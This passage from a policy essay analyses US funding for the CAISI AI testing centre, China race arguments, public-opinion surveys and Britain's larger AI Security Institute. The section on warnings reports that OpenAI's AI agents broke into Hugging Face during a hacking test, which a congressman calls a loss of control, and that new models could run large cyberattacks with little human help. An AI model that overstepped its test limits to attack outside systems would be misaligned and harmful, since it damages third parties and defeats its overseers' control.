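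People who want to stay ahead of China can use the same formula to argue for export controls. A larger Δ allows more safety, so in this model, slowing China down would give American companies time to be careful. This is close to Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The argument works only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. The leader always does so in the model because it has no other use for the time, but a real company might use it to release another product.

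The result also holds only if safety measures cause delay. Some do, such as holding back a release until researchers understand why a model behaves as it does. But a test that CAISI runs in a few weeks, at public expense and with a company's agreement, hardly delays anyone. Politicians who treat rules and testing money as the same thing therefore miss that the race is a much better argument against some rules than against CAISI's budget.

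### Does talk of a race change what the public wants?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several ways of describing an AI arms race in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that analysts saw an arms race beginning between the United States and China. One group then read a short article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. A second group read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

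Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, for example by agreeing on common safety standards. People tended to agree mildly with both. The article about staying ahead did little to change their answers, but the plain warning about war made people less supportive of investing in military AI.

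This is encouraging for people who fear that race talk automatically destroys support for safety. However, the article on staying ahead may have had little effect because everyone, including the control group, had already read about the arms race. The experiment compared different accounts of a race, so it cannot show what people would have said if nobody had mentioned one. It also dates from 2018, before most Americans had used a chatbot, and its questions were about policy in general rather than a specific sum or programme.

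In a more recent Gallup survey, from 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the national commission on AI. The survey measured opinion, not the effect of a message. Legislators could also ignore this opinion with little political risk, because few voters know that CAISI exists. The thermostat model of public opinion works for defence partly because people know roughly whether defence spending is rising or falling, which they don't know about funding for a $10 million testing centre.

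### Warnings about the AI systems themselves

In 2026, Congress also heard warnings that had little to do with a rival. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed that AI could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. IFP describes a hurried response in which the White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

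The administration prepared its $27 million request before these models appeared, so alarm about them did not prompt it. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill after Mythos came out and gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration had requested. The committee may have protected CAISI's funding within that sum, but it did not treat the new models as a reason to increase the laboratories' overall budget.

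A more dramatic warning came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The arguments for CAISI's funding had left out this kind of danger, which came from American agents and involved no foreign government.

The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified to the House Science Committee. Obernolte told him that the "loss of control at OpenAI" showed the urgency of CAISI's mission. Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and said the government struggled to recruit testers who could earn more in industry. FedScoop reports that Obernolte thought CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year".

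Obernolte had proposed the same figure four weeks earlier. The break-in gave him a better argument for it, but he did not ask for more. Kratsios's support may have mattered more because he speaks for the administration, but he named no sum. He may have been defending the increase the administration had already requested in April.

The committee votes on NIST's budget and on H.R. 9363 both came before the disclosure, so they cannot reflect it. The stopgap law came six weeks after the disclosure and left spending largely unchanged, but this is weak evidence about Congress's reaction because stopgaps normally continue old budgets. The Senate's November draft is a better test, since it came almost four months after the disclosure. Its published summary justifies the money for NIST by the need to stay "at the forefront" of AI and other fields, and does not mention the break-in or CAISI.

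Senate appropriators did respond to the danger of AI hacking in another bill. MeriTalk reports that they were worried about AI models finding unknown flaws in financial institutions' software. They told the Treasury to brief them on the risk within 180 days and kept its main cybersecurity account at its FY2026 level of $59 million. A briefing may lead to funding in a later year, but Congress can ask for one without taking money from another programme.

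The break-in at Hugging Face therefore seems to have changed statements much more than budgets so far. It may still influence the final FY2027 bills. The National Defense Education Act, a response to Sputnik, took almost a year to become law, and Congress had not finished its first regular budget since the break-in. But the Eisenhower administration also asked for $1.27 billion in extra defence money within months of Sputnik, and nothing comparable happened for AI testing in 2026. Some responses did not depend on an appropriation. For example, California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

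### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has spent far more than the United States on testing AI, although it has never had a lead over China to defend. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million (about $88 million) a year in 2025. That is almost nine times the appropriation for CAISI, its US counterpart, and Britain's national budget is much smaller.

IFP puts the difference higher, calculating that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That seems too high if the £66 million figure is right. American federal spending is about $7 trillion a year and British public spending about £1.3 trillion, so £66 million corresponds to roughly $350 million. IFP may have used a more recent British budget or included the cost of computing. Even $350 million would be 35 times what CAISI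 received.

Arguments about national competitiveness as well as danger helped to secure money that British officials then spent largely on AI safety. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to build up British capability and make the country a leader in science and technology. In June Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about the race to build extremely powerful AI, was appointed to run it. Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on testing, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute.

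In February 2025 the British government also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, four months before the Americans dropped the word. It said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Both countries moved towards the language of security, so the wording cannot explain why one testing body had several times the other's budget.

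Political institutions partly explain the difference in funding between Britain and the United States. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually get its spending plans through Parliament intact. CAISI's supporters have to persuade the administration, an authorizing committee, two appropriations subcommittees and both chambers, and a delay at any stage keeps the centre's funding at the previous year's level. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister at the time, also took a personal interest in AI safety and hosted an international summit on it in November 2023. In July 2026, CAISI's supporters had the science committee's unanimous vote and the support of the president's science adviser, but neither could appropriate money.
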